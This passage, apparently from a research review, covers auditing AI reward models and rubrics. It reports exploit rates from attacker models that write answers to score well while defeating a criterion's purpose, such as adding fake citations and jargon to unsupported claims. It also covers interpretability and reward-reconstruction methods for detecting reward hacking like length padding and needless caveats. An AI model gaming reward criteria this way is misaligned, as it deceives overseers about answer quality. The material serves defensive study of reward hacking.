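- Preference fit: researchers check how often the criteria apply and how well they predict people's choices.
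- Robustness: an attacker tries to exploit each criterion.

For the robustness test, an attacking model reads a criterion and writes 500 answers meant to score well on it while defeating its purpose. A rubric with 20 criteria therefore requires 10,000 attacks. A judge scores each answer, and 7 or more counts as high. A third model, the verifier, then decides whether each high-scoring answer is a real exploit, without seeing the judge's score. The exploit rate is the share of all attempts that the verifier confirms as exploits.

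Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from their own method with those from five earlier methods: AgentEval, Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric. Agreement among judges is on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Method that produced the rubrics | Agreement among judges | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% |
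| PReMISE | 0.53 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% |

Agreement among judges doesn't imply resistance to exploitation. Judges agreed about equally on the rubrics from AgentEval and Inverse CAI, but attackers exploited the Inverse CAI rubrics far more often. The rubrics with the least agreement were the hardest to exploit. One reason is that the agreement test uses ordinary answers, on which judges may agree even if the same fake citation would fool them all.

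A low exploit rate can also be misleading, because a criterion that rarely applies gives an attacker little to exploit but doesn't help to judge answers either. On one of the four datasets, the average prompt had fewer than one relevant criterion out of Auto-Rubric's 20.

After the audit, another model rewrites weak criteria using examples of the judge's mistakes. It can add a clause about what not to reward, cap the score when a condition isn't met, or split a criterion into parts. Roy and colleagues keep a revision only if it lowers the exploit rate in tests without reducing reliability. This cut the average exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. The exploit rate fell by 6.5 to 15.9 percentage points across the four datasets. When they allowed agreement to fall further, to 0.488, the average exploit rate dropped to 29.9%.

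These figures depend on the models involved. Three people labeled 42 high-scoring answers to check the verifier. By majority vote, they confirmed 16 of the 22 exploits it had flagged and found 3 it had missed. If the verifier makes similar errors before and after a revision, the improvement is more reliable than the exact rates. A stronger attacker might find exploits that this one missed. Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy against the revised rubrics, so the effect on reward hacking is unknown.

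Passing an audit also does not make a rubric better at predicting preferences. The DeepSeek-V3 judge correctly predicted people's choices 67.8% of the time without a rubric and 65.2% of the time with PReMISE's original rubric. Keeping only criteria that tended to favor the preferred answer raised accuracy to 68.6%, but those rubrics had an average exploit rate of 43.2%.

An attacker can also search for answers that a holistic model overrates, because the search needs only the model's scores. So far, auditors have mostly tested such models for biases they already suspected. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also favor the writing styles of particular language models and can be sensitive to the order of answer options. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length, heavy structure, jargon and vagueness had an average correlation of 0.36 with trained models'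 preferences and −0.12 with people's. A holistic model has no criterion to rewrite, so the developer has to retrain it or alter its internal state to fix such a fault.

### Reading a reward model's internal state

An auditor with access to a reward model's parameters can look inside the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides software for this and tests it on Skywork-Reward, a holistic model, and on ArmoRM. In a network like Skywork-Reward, the last step is a weighted sum of the final internal state. Each of the 32 layers adds an attention output a and a feed-forward output m to that state, so the reward splits exactly into

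$$r = b + w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right)$$

where w is the reward direction, h₀ the initial state and b a constant. Nadaf calls each term's value its attribution. The calculation takes about 10 seconds for a pair of answers, and it assigns most of the reward to the last few layers.

A component can have a large attribution even if changing it would barely change the reward. Nadaf tested this with activation patching, which replaces one component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and measures the new reward. In one Skywork comparison, the last feed-forward component had the largest attribution but almost no effect when patched, while the first feed-forward component had the largest effect. Across all 64 components, the average rank correlation between attribution and patching effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03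 for ArmoRM.

Nadaf's explanation is that later parts of the network can compensate for a change, while early layers affect everything after them. Compensation can't explain the result for the last component, because only a normalization step follows it. That component may add about the same amount to both answers, so that swapping its outputs changes little. The result is a good reason not to treat attributions as causes, but with only three pairs of answers per model, it doesn't establish how often they mislead.

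Patching every component takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 200 pairs would take 100 hours on one graphics processor. The software includes quick tests for known biases, such as a preference for confident answers, but its default version uses only one to three pairs per bias. Nadaf warns that these results are preliminary. Outsiders can't use these tools on a company's private reward model unless the company gives them access.

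*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the decomposition into the model instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, trained on ordinary preference comparisons, so it doesn't need attribute ratings. An auditor can see which features make up the single score, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

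### What changed during training

A decomposed reward computes a score for every attribute during training, so a developer only has to save the scores. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, a record of this kind showed that the credit for safety disclaimers was growing. With a holistic reward, the training record contains only the total, so the auditor has to choose other things to measure, such as length or the number of false claims.

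Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, instead reconstruct the reward from a policy's answers before and after training. The method works for either design, even if the auditor never sees the reward model. It takes the formula that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

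where c is the same for all answers to a prompt. If training makes one answer four times as likely and leaves another's probability unchanged, the first must have a reward 1.39β higher. In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a new network to pick the trained policy's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the original policy. The network's score estimates the reward.

They tested this on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the true and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89. They also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 preferred these to the original policies in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

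A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into features. The researchers trace a known problem by looking for features that contribute unusually much to examples of reward hacking. For length bias, they found 22 such features, covering verbose elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. The combined score of the suspicious features separated hacked from normal answers better than the original reward did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward.

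The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of known hacking, so it is better at explaining a problem than at discovering one. The best reconstructions also required around 50,000 pairs of answers. Different rewards can produce the same policy, so the reconstruction may not match the reward the developer used. The formula also assumes that training has found the best policy under a KL penalty, which is at best approximately true of a run that stops early.

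### How transparent a decomposed reward really is

The case for decomposition assumes that named parts are easier to understand than a single score, but the parts may be just as opaque. ArmoRM's 19 scores come from one shared network, and Nadaf found that its internal directions for four qualities, including safety and correctness, overlapped considerably. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork. However, ArmoRM relied on more distinct components for different qualities than Skywork did, so its named scores may reflect some separation.

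A decomposed reward model can be easier to audit even if its scorers are opaque, as long as each one measures something narrow. For example, an auditor can check a score for dosage accuracy against a list of correct doses, but no such list exists for overall quality. A failed check also shows which scorer needs repair. This advantage is strongest for facts and explicit requirements. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply expert-written criteria to research reports, the judges disagreed on 14% to 15% of verdicts about listing items or depth, but on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis.

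Another objection is that an auditor can have too many criteria to read. The 65 questions in Rao and Callison-Burch's test had 931 criteria, and scoring three systems with two judges produced 5,586 verdicts. Training sets are far larger. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, or roughly 324,000 across their 12,500 training prompts. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 5,400 hours.

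An auditor can instead read a random sample of the criteria. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of them. Sampling works well for finding repeated faults, such as a rubric writer that always rewards disclaimers, but it can easily miss a dangerous criterion that appears only once.

A readable rubric also shows an attacker what to target. Roy and colleagues think this is why their precise criteria were easier to attack than AgentEval's more general ones. If a criterion requires claims to rest on evidence, an attacker knows to add citations and technical language to unsupported claims.

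During training, though, a policy learns what earns reward by trial and error, so hiding the rubric offers little protection. Secrecy matters more if a model has already seen the rubric or if people write answers to suit it. Precise rubrics can also be robust. The version of Roy and colleagues' rubrics with the lowest exploit rate, 29.9%, kept its criteria specific and was harder to exploit than AgentEval's rubrics.

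### Whether people find more faults

No published study appears to have tested whether human auditors find more faults when they see separate scores. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models, such as Claude, tried to find faults in rubrics, but those experiments didn't include a holistic reward for comparison.

Separate scores could help auditors find a wrong weight or a faulty scorer, but a long list of scores might also distract them from what is missing, much as Zhang's judges overlooked omissions when they checked an answer claim by claim. Researchers could test this by planting the same faults in both kinds of reward and giving auditors equal time with the same answers. They would have to include faults in the scorers, the weights and the attribute list, and count false alarms as well as correct findings.
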